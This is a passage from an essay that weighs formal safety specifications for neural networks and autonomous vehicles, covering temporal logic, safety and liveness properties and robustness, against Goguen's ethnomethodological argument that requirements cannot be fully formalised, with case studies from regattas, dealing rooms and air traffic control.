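# Formal Safety Specifications for Learned Systems and the Ethnomethodological Critique of Formal Requirements

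## Formal specifications, learned systems and ethnomethodology

A formal specification states, in a language with exact mathematical meaning, how a system must behave, so that a program can check whether it does. Engineers write them for hardware and software whose failure would be dangerous, and researchers have been trying to write them for systems built on machine learning. Ethnomethodology is a branch of sociology that studies how people make their everyday activities orderly and recognisable to one another. In the 1980s and 1990s, sociologists and computer scientists who drew on it argued that formal requirements cannot fully capture the activities a computer system has to fit into.

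A machine can check whether a car keeps a minimum distance from the car ahead. UN Regulation 157 on automated lane-keeping systems, reproduced by the legal database Lexploria, defines this distance as the car's present speed multiplied by a minimum time gap. The speed comes from a sensor and the gap from a table. At 15 metres per second with a gap of 1.5 seconds, the minimum distance is 22.5 metres, and two people with the same measurements will agree on whether the car kept it.

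Applying the instruction "Let the pedestrian go first when appropriate" seems to require knowing how streets work. *Yield Decisions And Perceived Right Of Way At Junctions* (2026) quotes a similar rule, Rule H2 of the British Highway Code. At a junction, drivers should give way to pedestrians who are crossing, or "waiting to cross", the road the driver is turning into or out of. But a person at the kerb may be waiting to cross or waiting for a friend. The University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023) describes a case from 18 hours of video that researchers analysed. A family of four stood at the edge of a residential street with no crossing, and the two adults waved a self-driving car on as it slowed down. The car stopped beside them for 11 seconds, then moved off just as they began to walk. The footage is weak evidence about present-day cars, but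 it shows that who should go first can change with a gesture, one that a human driver would have understood without consulting a rule.

The contrast is less sharp than it looks. When another vehicle cuts in, Regulation 157 requires the car to restore its gap "at the next available opportunity without any harsh braking", a phrase that gives no numerical limit for "harsh". The introduction to the regulation, which the car-industry site MarkLines reproduces, also limits the system to roads that bar pedestrians and cyclists, so the drafters did not need a rule about letting pedestrians go first.

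### From requirement to proof

A requirement is a property that a system should have in order to succeed where people use it. For an automatic emergency brake, a first attempt at a requirement might be that the car should not run into things. A specification restates part of the requirement in a formal language. The implementation is what engineers build, which here consists of a camera, a neural network that picks out objects in the images, a controller and the brakes. A proof is a mathematical argument that a mathematical description of the implementation satisfies the specification.

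Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, use an emergency brake of this sort as an example and specify it as follows:

G [AV moving ⇒ dist(x_AV, x_env) > Δ]

G means "at every moment", AV is the autonomous vehicle, the two x's are the positions of the vehicle and of an object in its surroundings, and Δ is a minimum safe distance that someone has to choose. The formula means that whenever the car is moving, it is more than Δ away from the objects around it. It is written in signal temporal logic. Temporal logics are formal languages for statements about what holds always, eventually, or until something else happens, and signal temporal logic can also handle continuous quantities such as distance.

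In the standard set-up that Seshia and colleagues describe, verification takes as input the system S, a model E of its environment, and the property Φ that S must satisfy in that environment. The procedure composes S with E, which amounts to running the described system in the described environment, and checks whether any run violates Φ. If it finishes, it returns either a proof that no run does or a counterexample.

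The proof covers only S, E and Φ as written. If E assumes that no vehicle ever reverses, a lorry can still back into the car even when the proof is flawless. If Δ is one metre, the proof does not show whether one metre is enough. A cyclist who squeezes past the slowly moving car at half a metre breaks Φ, although the car has done nothing wrong, so anyone who wants a proof has to add an assumption to E about how close cyclists come. The proof then depends on a claim about what people do in traffic. Specialists in formal methods would not dispute any of this. A verification program takes written descriptions as its input, and the specialists have to determine by other means whether those descriptions fit the road and whether Φ expresses what people wanted from the brake.

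### Two senses of "safety property"

In formal methods, "safety property" has a strict meaning. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such sequences. A program has the property if all its runs belong to the set. A safety property stipulates that some "bad thing" never happens, and the bad thing must be irremediable and must happen at an identifiable point. Tripakis (2019), in *Safety and Liveness*, writes the condition on a property L like this:

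for every σ ∉ L there is a k such that, for every ρ, σ[1..k] · ρ ∉ L

Here σ is a run that violates the property, σ[1..k] is its first k states, and ρ is any infinite continuation. Every violation shows up after finitely many steps, and nothing later can undo it. The braking formula meets this condition, at least if one samples the drive at discrete moments, because a run fails as soon as the car is moving with an object at distance Δ or less.

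"The car eventually reaches its destination" is not a safety property, because however long the car has been stuck, it may still arrive. Alpern and Schneider call a property a liveness property if every finite beginning can be continued in a way that satisfies it, and they prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. "Wait until the pedestrian has crossed" combines the two. The safety part is that the car does not go before the pedestrian has crossed, and the liveness part is that the pedestrian eventually crosses. In the Copenhagen video, a car that held to the safety part would have stood there for as long as the family kept waving it on. A strict safety property can never require anything to happen, so a car that never leaves its garage satisfies the braking formula.

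The strict definition concerns the logical form of a property, not danger. Serving requests in the order they arrive, one of Alpern and Schneider's own examples, would be a safety property even for an office printer. They concede that it would be naive to hope for a proof that their definition is correct, since good and bad things "are not well-defined concepts". The definition requires the bad thing to be discrete, but the reason it counts as bad has to come from outside the formalism.

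People who work on AI often use "safety property" more broadly, for any condition whose violation counts as dangerous. A clear example is the duty in Regulation 157 not to endanger the vehicle's occupants or any other road user, which no program can check until somebody decides which situations count as endangering. The broad sense also includes conditions that fail the strict definition for a technical reason. For instance, a limit on the share of tumours that a screening program misses applies to a whole population of cases, so no single run can violate it. From here on, "safety property" has the broad sense unless "strict" precedes it.

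### What makes a system learned

A learned system has at least one component whose behaviour engineers fitted to data instead of writing it out as rules. In the commonest arrangement, the data are m pairs (x_i, y_i), for example an image and the label that a person gave it. The network computes a function f_w, where w is a long list of numbers, its weights. Training is a search for the w that makes this quantity as small as possible:

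L_S(w) = (1/m) Σ ℓ(w, (x_i, y_i)) + λR(w)

The loss ℓ measures how badly the network does on one example, and the sum averages it over all the examples. R penalises complicated solutions, and λ sets how heavily. People labelled pictures, and an optimisation procedure found weights that reproduce their labels reasonably well, but nothing in the expression defines a pedestrian.

*Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes (Bollig, 2026), gives the example of an image classifier for animals, which is presumably correct when it recognises a dog as a dog and a cat as a cat. But defining mathematically when a picture shows a dog is extremely hard, and anyone who could do it would probably not need the network.

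The difficulty of specifying what a network should do is separate from the difficulty of reading its weights, as another of Bollig's examples helps to show. The example has two tiny networks with the same structure. One has weights of 1, −1 and 0, and a reader can work out with a little algebra that it returns the larger of its two inputs. The other has weights such as 0.33 and 1.13, and what it computes is much less clear. It returns 3.049 for inputs 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93, so it looks like a rough version of the maximum. One can write a specification for this second network without understanding it, by requiring that the output always be within 0.1 of the larger input. The first two results meet this requirement, but the third is off by 0.21 and is therefore a counterexample. Such a specification is possible because "the larger of two numbers" is defined independently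 of the network, whereas "contains a dog" has no such definition to compare the network's answer with.

A component can be learned and still have a formal specification. Seshia and colleagues point out that a network trained to sort lists can have the same specification as any other sorting program. But for tasks that imitate human perception, they judge a formal specification "very hard, if not impossible" to write. They propose specifying the whole system instead, which they think can be done precisely, "at least for engineered systems". The braking formula, for example, refers to motion and distance but not to what a pedestrian looks like. Other formal properties, such as robustness, also avoid the question of what a pedestrian looks like. Robustness requires only that small changes to an image do not change the answer. How much these approaches achieve depends partly on what one thinks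 a word like "pedestrian" means in use, a subject ethnomethodologists have discussed at length.

### How people produce recognisable order

Harold Garfinkel (1917–2011), the American sociologist who founded ethnomethodology, wrote his doctorate at Harvard under Talcott Parsons. In *On "Technomethodology"*, Dourish and Button (1998) recount that Parsons explained social order by arguing that people coordinate because they act in accordance with shared rules and norms. Garfinkel doubted that order followed so smoothly from rules. He wanted to know what people do, in the situation and with whatever is at hand, to produce activity that others can recognise as a queue, a greeting or a seminar.

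The name "ethnomethodology" dates from 1954. According to vom Lehn's *Ethnomethodology* (2017), Garfinkel and his colleague Saul Mendlovitz used it in a conference paper on jurors, for the methods by which jurors made their talk intelligible as jury deliberation rather than some other kind of meeting. Ethnomethodologists call such methods "members' methods". Crabtree's *On the Practical Availability of Work-Practice* quotes a passage in which Garfinkel and Harvey Sacks explain that they use "member" to refer to mastery of natural language, not to a person. This mastery is roughly the competence that lets someone speak and act in ways that others find sensible.

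Accountability is a central idea in ethnomethodology. An action is accountable if other people can observe it and report what it is. Dourish and Button found that readers in computing kept taking the word in its moral sense, and they insist that it has nothing to do with holding anybody responsible. Bassetti (2014), reviewing *More Studies in Ethnomethodology* by Garfinkel's student Kenneth Liberman, describes how people in Liberman's study crossed a road. Some made a show of not noticing the traffic, to gain access to the roadway. Others kept moving so as to merge into the flow. In Liberman's analysis, the movements these people used to cross also showed everyone present what they were doing. Showing this helped them cross, and drivers rely on it to decide whether someone at the kerb is waiting to cross.

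The other relevant idea is the indexical expression, whose sense depends on who uses it, when, where and for what purpose. Dourish and Button's example is "hello". At the start of a conversation it is a greeting, but elsewhere it can be a request for attention, an enquiry, a signal of surprise or a howl of derision. Hearers work out which it is from its place in the conversation. Philosophers had long recognised that some expressions, such as "here" and "now", depend on context, and it was natural to think that a fuller statement, giving the coordinates and the date, could remove the dependence. Garfinkel went further, holding that all talk and conduct is indexical and that no amount of further specification can change this. Even if a dictionary listed every use of "hello", the hearer would still have to decide which entry applied.

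On this view, written instructions have the same problem. Garfinkel studied people who coded information by following a set of instructions and found, in vom Lehn's summary, that their decisions often needed ad hoc considerations which the instructions did not mention. Crabtree gives an example involving experts. Conversation analysts transcribe recorded talk with a fixed set of symbols, in which an equals sign marks a change of speaker with virtually no pause. One analyst reported on an email list being unable to hear the difference between this and an ordinary transition without a gap, and so used the sign only to carry one speaker's turn over to a new line. Crabtree concludes that applying any set of rules takes judgement, and that no set could cover the details of every possible case. The anecdote does not establish such a general claim, because it could just as well show that this symbol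 was poorly defined. Someone who believes in specification will want to try a better definition before giving up.

Ethnomethodologists do not oppose rules. They accept that people use rules but deny that rules determine what people do. Vom Lehn gives the example of basketball, where the practices of playing, rather than a rulebook, make a ball game basketball. The rules become relevant when players orient to them, for instance to treat a move as a violation. Ethnomethodologists also profess indifference to the practical and political problems of the people they study, so their descriptions do not include advice on whether to write more rules or fewer. In the 1990s, the computer scientist Joseph Goguen went further and turned the description of practice into an argument about computer systems. He claimed that requirements cannot be completely formalised because their meaning depends on the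 situation of use.

From here on, "the critique" refers to Goguen's claim and the ethnomethodology behind it. It was aimed at requirements for systems whose rules programmers wrote by hand. No single author appears to have extended it fully to learned systems, so some of the steps have to be reconstructed. Does the critique also apply to formal safety specifications for systems that learned their behaviour from examples? If some of it does, which parts of the safety properties can engineers still state formally?

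## The argument that requirements cannot be completely formalised

Goguen was writing about computer systems, but the reasoning behind his claim came from studies of people following ordinary written rules. In *Record-Keeping and the Intake Process in a Public Welfare Agency*, Zimmerman (1969) examined a welfare office, which he gave the pseudonym Lakeside Office. Before staff could help applicants, they had to build a case showing that each applicant met a program's eligibility requirements. In related fieldwork, Zimmerman watched the receptionists who passed new applicants on to the next stage. Their rule was to take cases in order and put each one in the next available cell of an assignment chart. Once, when applying the rule literally caused a problem, the receptionist could still have followed it, but suspended it for that case and regarded this as a reasonable solution.

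Writing the exception down, as someone who believes in written rules might suggest, would not have made the office's rule complete. Garfinkel's reason is known as the et cetera problem. Every rule carries an unspoken "and so on", an understanding that the people who use it will deal sensibly with the cases it does not mention, and an exception added to the rule carries one too. If the office had let receptionists skip any caseworker who was running late, somebody would still have had to decide how late a caseworker had to be, and whether to skip one who was nearly finished.

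*Sacks and Garfinkel, Early On* (Burns, 2025) describes a taped conversation, probably from 1963 or 1964, in which Garfinkel and Sacks argued about the problem. Garfinkel was puzzled by the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's "language games", the various activities in which people use words. He could see what Wittgenstein was pointing at, but could not say once and for all what counted as a game. He was most interested in games whose rules already exist, because the players still have to manage whatever comes up while they follow the rules.

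Sacks had made a similar point about descriptions. Anyone can extend a description indefinitely, so a reader can take any description to be as complete or incomplete as any other. If all descriptions are incomplete, incompleteness is not a special fault of formal specifications, and a critic has to show that what a specification leaves out matters to somebody.

Lucy Suchman brought this line of thought into computing with *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), a study of people using a photocopier with an "intelligent" help system. Button and Dourish, in *Technomethodology*, summarise the book as showing that the interface was bound to fail its users because it did not fit their working practices. Suchman argued more generally that plans are a resource people draw on while they act, and do not determine what they do. Goguen and Linde (1993), in *Techniques for Requirements Elicitation*, apply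 to software projects Suchman's observation that people typically use plans afterwards, to make past events look coherent. According to the plan, engineers first settle the requirements, then design the system, then write the code. In practice they keep reconsidering the requirements while designing and coding, sometimes after delivery, and leave much of this work undocumented.

### Goguen's version

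Goguen worked in the Programming Research Group at Oxford and helped design OBJ, a family of formal specification languages, so he was not hostile to formal methods. In *The Dry and the Wet*, Goguen (1992) calls formal information that is insensitive to context "dry" and informal information that depends on its situation "wet". The symbols in a computer program are dry, while what users and managers tell each other and the analysts who interview them is wet. Requirements engineering, the work of finding out what the requirements are, has to reconcile the two.

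Goguen and Linde think analysts often can't find out what people do by asking them. When researchers asked people how they tie their shoelaces, the answers were hopeless, because people teach each other to tie a bow by showing and hardly ever by telling. Social scientists call the gap between what people can do and what they can describe the say-do problem, and philosophers call such knowledge tacit. Goguen and Linde advise analysts not to ask people to describe what they do not normally describe, or else not to believe the answers. But they also mention that a sailor or a maker of model ships, who has words for knots and their parts, might describe tying a bow much better. This weakens their point somewhat, since at least some knowledge is tacit only because people have never needed words for it, and an analyst might supply them.

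Goguen and Luqi (1995), in *Formal Methods and Social Context in Software Development*, give the fullest statement of the argument. (Luqi is a computer scientist at the Naval Postgraduate School in California.) They begin with accountability, which they understand in a stronger sense than Dourish and Button do: members of a group can ask one another to justify certain actions, and those are the actions that matter socially to the group. It follows, they think, that social life is orderly, because the participants themselves must be able to understand it. An analyst who discovers the participants' own methods and categories can therefore understand it too. But the order is situated, by which they mean that one can fully understand an event only in relation to the concrete situation in which it occurs. They list six qualities of situatedness, taken from Goguen (1994), in *Requirements Engineering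 as the Reconciliation of Social and Technical Issues*, and inspired in part by Suchman:

- Emergent: the members of a group construct social events together, through their interactions, so the psychology of individuals cannot explain them.
- Local: people construct actions and interpretations in a particular context, at a particular time and place.
- Contingent: how people interpret an event depends on the current situation, including how they interpreted what came before. They negotiate interpretations, and they can reinterpret or even modify a rule on the spot, as the receptionist did.
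- Embodied: actions belong to bodies in physical surroundings, and where somebody stands or points may be essential to what the action means.
- Open: no theory of social events is final, because later events or further analysis may force a revision.
- Vague: people spell out practical information only as far as it is useful to do so, and leave the rest to tacit knowledge.

Of these qualities, "emergent" and "embodied" describe events, "open" describes theories about events, and "vague" describes information. An event can be emergent and embodied and still be easy to record formally. A handshake is both, and a contract database can record that it took place. Formalisation is made difficult mostly by the claims that people can alter a rule as they apply it, that no account of what may happen is final, and that people leave part of what they know unsaid.

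Goguen and Luqi take the retrospective hypothesis from the same 1994 chapter. It holds that it becomes clear what the requirements really are only when the system is operating successfully in its social and organisational setting. On a modest reading, the clients had needs all along but discovered them late. Goguen and Linde give ordinary reasons for this, for instance that clients change their minds once they see what is possible. On a bolder reading, the requirements did not exist at the start. Siddiqi (1994), in *Challenging Universal Truths of Requirements Engineering*, quotes Goguen as saying that requirements "do not already exist", but emerge from interactions between the analyst and the client organisation.

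Goguen and Luqi's evidence is that requirements for large, complex systems are usually wrong at first and keep changing. This is consistent with both the modest and the bold reading, and with some small systems having correct requirements from the start. The modest reading is enough to create a problem for anyone who wants a final specification before the system goes into use, but the bold reading needs more support than this evidence provides.

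### The four premises

Goguen and Luqi give their reason for the main conclusion in a single sentence: requirements "cannot be fully separated from their social context". They do not set out the steps in between. A reconstruction from their text, and from the studies it draws on, needs four premises:

1. People settle in the situation what counts as meeting a requirement.
2. The competence with which they settle it is partly tacit.
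3. Nobody can list the situations in advance.
4. A formal text fixes its meaning in advance.

Therefore, no formal text captures the requirement completely.

Premise 1 generalises from cases like the receptionist's and corresponds to the local and contingent qualities. Premise 2 comes from Goguen and Linde's discussion of tacit knowledge and from the quality of vagueness. Premise 3 comes from the quality of openness and the et cetera problem. Premise 4 is what Goguen means when he calls formal information "dry".

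To see what each premise contributes, let V(s) be the verdict that competent people would reach in situation s on whether the system did what it should, and let F(s) be the verdict of a formula that an engineer wrote beforehand. The formula captures the requirement completely if

F(s) = V(s) for every situation s that can arise.

The fact that nobody can list the situations does not rule this out, because a general rule can settle cases that nobody has listed. "Return the larger of two numbers", for example, covers infinitely many pairs. The argument therefore also depends on the claim that people settle V case by case rather than reading it off a general rule. An engineer might reply that the experts must be following some rule, perhaps without knowing it, and propose to extract it from them. The premise about tacit competence is meant to block this reply. The argument also requires the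 premise that a formal text cannot change its meaning whenever people's verdicts change, because if F could do that, there would be no mismatch.

Even if all four premises are true, they establish only that nobody can be sure beforehand that F will agree with V in every situation that arises. F might still do so, because the engineer was lucky or the setting is uneventful. This conclusion is weaker than the one the argument draws, but it still matters for safety, since people who produce a proof generally want to be sure beforehand.

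The argument is also limited to complete formalisation. A formula that agrees with people's verdicts in 99 situations out of 100 is incomplete but may be very useful. Whether it is safe depends on what happens in the remaining situation. If the car stops for a pedestrian who did not want to cross, somebody is delayed by 11 seconds. The argument does not address how often the formula will be wrong or how bad the errors will be.

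Another objection is that the argument treats specifications as descriptions of people's work, which they need not be. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, separates the machine that engineers will build from its environment. A requirement is a condition on things in the environment. A specification is a restricted kind of requirement that contains enough information for a programmer to build the machine without knowing anything more about the environment. For example, a specification for a controller's screen might include the clause "an item stays where the user puts it", which is easy to formalise however subtle the user's reasons for putting it there.

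Jackson's distinction is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a specification has to describe the workplace. But somebody still has to judge whether a machine that meets the specification will bring about the condition people wanted in the environment, as with the emergency brake and its Δ. The distinction moves the difficulty from the specification to that judgement, where the four premises still apply.

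### The Henley Regatta in 32 lines

Goguen tested the argument on a boat race. At the Henley Regatta, boats race two at a time and the winners advance. Goguen and Luqi start from a newspaper's list of the draw for the Visitors' Cup. In heat 1, Jesus College, Cambridge, meets Christ Church. In heat 8, Lady Margaret meets the winner of heat 1, and so on up to a final between the winners of heats 25 and 26. The same information could be drawn as a tree, put on a scoreboard or read aloud. All these forms represent the same abstract data type, a structure defined by the operations people can perform on it, regardless of how it is written.

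They specify the structure in OBJ3, a version of OBJ that a computer can execute. The specification has a sort (a type of thing) for boats and another for regattas, and versions of both with a question mark for boats and regattas that are not yet decided. A single boat counts as a trivial regatta. The most important operation adds a heat:

heat : Reg? Reg? Boat? → Reg?

It takes two regattas and a boat, and returns a larger regatta in which the winners of the first two race each other and the boat is the winner. Before anyone has rowed, the part of the draw that leads through heat 1 to heat 8 looks like this:

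heat(heat('JesusCam, 'ChristCh, ?), 'LadyM, ?)

Another operation extracts the winner, and in its simplest form it obeys the equation

winner(heat(R, R′, B)) = B

To complete the definition, the model must also have no "junk", meaning that the given operations can build every regatta in it, and no "confusion", meaning that two expressions stand for the same regatta only if their equality follows from the equations. Any two models that meet these conditions have the same structure. The specification therefore defines precisely what a draw is, but leaves open whether it is printed as a table or a tree.

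The code has 3 modules and 32 lines, and Goguen and Luqi ran it with many test cases. They then explain what it leaves out. An actual regatta has a rule book, but it also has disagreements, which the Stewards and other officials negotiate. Much of what happens depends on local details, nobody could formalise everything that might occur, and people know a good deal about running the event that they have never put into words. Goguen and Luqi doubt that the Stewards would be interested in the code. They find it too precise and rigid to reflect a real sporting event, but think it could be useful to someone designing a system to store and display the results.

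In the equation, B is whatever boat somebody enters as the winner. The specification contains no finishing line or disqualifications. If two crews clash oars and the Stewards take an hour to decide what to do, the third place in the expression remains a question mark until they decide. The code can be exact because the Stewards do the part of the work that the four premises are about and supply the result as an input.

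The specification is also incomplete in a more humdrum way. The heat operation accepts any boat as the winner, including one that was not in the race, so

heat('JesusCam, 'ChristCh, 'Oriel)

is a well-formed regatta in which Oriel wins without rowing. (A separate operation, which sets the winner by pointing to one of the two sides, does not allow this.) An extra condition would close the gap, and a careful programmer could find it without any sociology. If Goguen is right, no number of extra conditions would do the same for the Stewards' negotiations. An incomplete specification therefore supports the critique only if the missing part is of the kind that more specification would not supply, and many of the examples in this literature do not clearly pass that test.

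### Dealers, fault finders and air traffic controllers

Goguen and Luqi call the regatta an artificial case study. They also report two studies from real workplaces, in which researchers at Oxford analysed video of people at work. One took place in financial dealing rooms. Dealers recorded each deal by hand on a paper ticket, often in a very rapid, abbreviated script, and mistakes could be extremely expensive. Officially a deal is a 6-tuple, an ordered list of six items:

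(instrument, quantity, date, buyer, seller, price)

Recording six items for each deal is adequate for registering it legally, but it was far from adequate in the dealing room, where a deal may be part of a package that dealers negotiate all at once. They might buy a stock on one market and sell it on another, along with a related foreign exchange transaction. The six items do not show which deals belong together or depend on each other.

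The example shows well that a formal description can serve one purpose and fail another, but it is weaker evidence that requirements resist formalisation. A designer who knew about the packages could add a data type for them, much as the regatta specification builds large regattas out of small ones. A stronger claim from the dealing rooms concerns a voice recognition system that a group was designing to record deals automatically. The designers argued that it would need to recognise only a few words, mostly numbers and some jargon. The video analysis convinced the researchers that the system could not support the complex interactions that took place. Goguen and Luqi estimate that this potentially saved about a million pounds in prototyping and testing. But the saving came from not building a prototype, so the prediction was not tested on one. They do say that dealers had rejected many earlier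 systems, sometimes by throwing the equipment at the wall.

The other study concerned an office in a telecommunications company whose staff restored service when lines went down by finding and connecting alternative lines. The company was designing a new database for them, and the analysis suggested that it might make the information they needed harder to get. The researchers found that the staff already used a structure of their own, a graph of the faulty route and its possible alternatives, labelled with capacities, locations and telephone numbers. Close observation of wet, situated work had thus identified a formal object that would suit the work better than the one the designers had in mind. The researchers also found that a huge video wall would not help, because staff often point at particular items, and colleagues cannot tell which one is meant when the image is distant. This pointing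 is an example of the embodied quality, and a smaller display at the desk would let staff touch the item they mean.

Software engineers and sociologists from Lancaster University together studied a safety-critical workplace, the London Air Traffic Control Centre, while designing a new interface to its flight database. Sommerville, Rodden and colleagues explain in *Integrating ethnography into the requirements engineering process* that the radar showed controllers where aircraft were, but not where trouble might arise in a few minutes. For that, controllers used a paper strip for each flight, listing details such as its destination, its height and the time it would pass over a radio beacon. They arranged the strips in racks, and an experienced controller could see at a glance that one aircraft was catching up with another.

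The fieldwork suggested that having the computer sort the strips, as a designer would naturally want to do, would remove a safety check. When controllers placed a new strip by hand, they attended to it and to the related strips around it, and could spot a conflict early. Assistants also read the strips as they fitted them, newly printed, into coloured holders that showed the direction of flight, and noticed such things as a familiar flight number heading for the wrong airport. The official manual did not mention the value of this tedious handling. It told controllers to normally order the strips by time of arrival over a beacon, but some had developed a different order that worked for them.

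The team derived several requirements, including that the system should not place new strips in a default position, assign them to coloured holders, or reorder the board when a strip was added or removed. All of these are easy to formalise. A specification could state the last one as "at every moment, if the controller has not moved a strip, the order of the existing strips stays the same", and a program could check it. No formula contains the reason for the requirement, which is that handling a strip makes a person look at it. Jackson's distinction works rather well here, because the engineers needed the fieldwork to arrive at the formula but, once they had it, did not need to formalise the controllers' attention as well.

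Viller and Sommerville's *Social analysis in the requirements engineering process*, a later paper from the same university, describes a harder case, in which controllers sometimes deliberately put flights on conflicting paths to solve an immediate problem and afterwards returned them to safe routes. If an engineer had specified that "no two flights are ever on conflicting paths", which is a safety property in the strict sense, every such manoeuvre would have violated it, although the controllers regarded these manoeuvres as part of doing the job well. A specification that set a minimum distance between aircraft need not have this problem, since the controller can separate the flights before they come that close. The finding therefore counts only against the first specification. An engineer could hardly have learned from the manual which specification was better.

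The Lancaster team also argued about formalisation among themselves. The engineers wrote a very simple mathematical specification of some data types and said that it defined their "semantics", or meaning. The sociologists found this alien, and objected that mathematics could not capture meanings because people negotiate them socially. According to Sommerville and colleagues, the two groups realised only after much mutual incomprehension that they were using the word differently. The engineers used it for the behaviour of a single entity, which they wanted to communicate unambiguously to other developers, and the sociologists used it for what the entity means to a particular observer in a particular context. Both groups could be right, and the specification served the engineers' purpose.

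The clearest case of harm from a formal model is a print shop that Button and Dourish describe, summarising a study Button had worked on. Orders came in unevenly, so the machines and their operators sometimes could not keep up and sometimes stood idle. The operators evened out the flow with ad hoc practices that appeared in no formal description of the work. Then the firm introduced software that organised the work according to a formal model, which prevented them from doing this. They missed deadlines and had to work a lot of overtime. A better model might have allowed for these practices, but the software enforced an incomplete description of the work, so the operators could no longer make up for what was missing.

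### From fieldwork to design

Designers who accept this argument still need to know how to apply it, and ethnomethodologists have found it hard to tell them. Button and Dourish describe the difficulty as a pair of paradoxes. Designers introduce technology to support a large activity, such as running a print shop, and in doing so transform the small practices by which people carry it out. That gives them a reason to study those practices first. But a new system will change the practices whatever the designers do, so a detailed account of current work may be little help in predicting how people will work afterwards. Button and Dourish note that ethnomethodologists are used to analysing practice and not to "inventing the future". They propose that designers borrow general ideas from ethnomethodology instead of trying to build in the findings from one workplace. One such idea is that a system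 should continuously offer its users an account of what it is doing.

The Lancaster engineers had a similar experience. Ethnography, meaning long periods of observation in the workplace, gave them background knowledge and what Sommerville and colleagues call pointers to appropriate design decisions, but not specific, detailed requirements. Viller and Sommerville list several obstacles: the studies take a long time and depend on the skill of the individual ethnographer, the results are long descriptive texts, sociologists and software developers speak different languages, and general lessons are hard to draw from the details of one setting. They responded by turning the sociology into a method that engineers could use without a sociologist. The method has lists of questions, such as "How do they fail?" about plans and procedures, and uses an industry-standard diagram notation for the answers.

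In *Representations and Requirements*, Anderson argues that designers have misunderstood ethnography. They treat it as a way of collecting data about users, but in the social sciences it is a way of analysing and writing. Designers who want a feel for a setting can spend time there, which requires patience and minimal social skills but no ethnography. Anderson hoped ethnography might get designers to question how they frame problems, including what he calls "the dogma of formalism", the assumption that a description is of value to designers only if it is in a formal or semi-formal notation.

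These complaints show that the critique is much more useful for finding faults in a specification than for producing a replacement, which engineers need to build a system. They don't show that any of its premises is false. Siddiqi, who was sympathetic to Goguen, called it a conundrum that the social perspective requires observations grounded in real settings while system development requires formalism and abstraction.

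### Degrees of formalisation

Goguen responded to the conundrum by treating formality as a matter of degree. Goguen and Luqi describe a scale of formalisation from dry to wet. In the driest kind, even the language used to describe the model is formal. In less formal kinds, the model may be precise while people explain it in ordinary English. A cooking recipe is somewhere in the middle. It has quantities, an order of steps and a stylised vocabulary, but the cook has to decide when the onions are soft. Goguen and Luqi think a very formal recipe would be unhelpful, if anyone could write one at all.

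They also say that formalisation is likely to succeed in narrow, orderly domains with long traditions, rule books, referees and regulating bodies, and to do badly where there are many special cases or where much of the knowledge is tacit. A boat race is easier to formalise than a children's game, which is much easier than politics. Part of the reason may be that sports officials have already done some of the formalising. They have spent decades writing rules to settle arguments, and have appointed people to decide whatever the rules do not cover.

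For information that depends heavily on its situation, Goguen and Luqi recommend keeping a pointer from the formal requirement to records of its context, such as video clips, interviews or sample documents. Someone who later wonders why the strips must not sort themselves could then look up the reason. They also want tools that make requirements easy to revise, because the retrospective hypothesis implies a lot of revision. They do not reject proof, but they write that the most rigorous levels of formality are very expensive and worth the effort only for the critical aspects of a system, which presumably include the parts whose failure could kill people.

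Goguen remained interested in formal methods afterwards and did not regard formal specification as a mistake. Luqi and Goguen (1997), in *Formal Methods*, still expected that applying these methods successfully would bring software development closer to a true engineering discipline. Goguen's later paper, *Semiotics, Compassion and Value-Centered Design*, rejects extreme relativism and presents its use of ethnomethodology as a matter of practical results rather than "ideological purity".

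The sentence "Any use of a formalism is situated" in Goguen and Luqi sits awkwardly with this moderation. They infer from it that every formalisation will be emergent, contingent, local, open and vague. If this is a reason to doubt formal requirements, it also seems to be a reason to doubt much else. People use arithmetic in situations too, and a shopkeeper may let a customer off the last two pence, but nobody concludes that addition is incomplete. A requirement in plain English is also written in advance, and by Sacks's reasoning a reader can extend it indefinitely. The argument applies equally to the OBJ code and the Henley rule book, so it gives no reason to prefer either.

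The argument can survive this objection if it specifies who applies the text. A person applying a rule can supply the "and so on", as the receptionist did, but a program can do so only if somebody wrote that part down as well. Goguen and Luqi come close to saying this when they write, in their list of the problems of formal methods, that "without human intervention" a formalisation will often be inadequate for its intended application. On this reading, the critique is about formal texts that operate with nobody in a position to overrule them. It has little force against the regatta code, which takes effect only when the Stewards apply it, but a good deal against the print shop's software. The operators' own practices would have been just as incomplete if written down, but the operators could have departed from them when a large order came in.

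## What formal specifications of learned systems say

A verification program cannot supply an unwritten "and so on". If the critique applies to formal texts that nobody can overrule, it ought to apply to specifications of neural networks. How much it weakens them depends on what they contain, and many contain very little about the network's task. In 2018 Seshia and colleagues gathered the properties that researchers had been using, often without presenting them as specifications, and sorted them by meaning. Most properties people try to prove about networks today still fit one of their categories.

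An invented example will do for several of these properties. Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with the function

f(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ − x₂

where x₁ is the applicant's yearly income and x₂ the applicant's debt, both in units of £20,000. The bank lends whenever the score is positive. A trained network would compute something far more complicated, but the properties would have the same form.

### Conditions on inputs and outputs

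The most general kind of property for a network that turns one input into one output is

for all x, P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x))

The output must meet the postcondition Q whenever the input meets the precondition P. The bank might want to ensure that it lends to anyone who earns at least £40,000 and owes at most £60,000. P is then "x₁ ≥ 2 and x₂ ≤ 3", and Q is "the score is positive". The lowest score in that region is 2·2 − 3 = 1, so the property holds. Verification programs usually search instead for an input that meets P and violates Q.

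For a network that sorts lists, P and Q can describe the whole task. Most specifications of this kind are partial and constrain the output only for inputs in one region. The bank's condition, for example, does not cover an applicant who earns £30,000.

### Robustness

Local robustness means that the network's answer stays the same for all inputs within a stated distance of a given input x₀:

for all x, ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε ⇒ label(x) = label(x₀)

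The bars with the infinity sign stand for the largest change in any single input, so all inputs may change at once, each by up to ε in either direction. This is an input-output condition whose precondition is "x is near x₀".

Take an applicant at (1, 1), who earns £20,000, owes £20,000 and scores 1. The score is lowest when income falls by ε and debt rises by ε:

2(1 − ε) − (1 + ε) = 1 − 3ε

The bank therefore lends to every applicant in this neighbourhood exactly when ε is below 1/3. At ε = 1/3, an applicant at (2/3, 4/3) scores zero and gets no loan, which is a counterexample.

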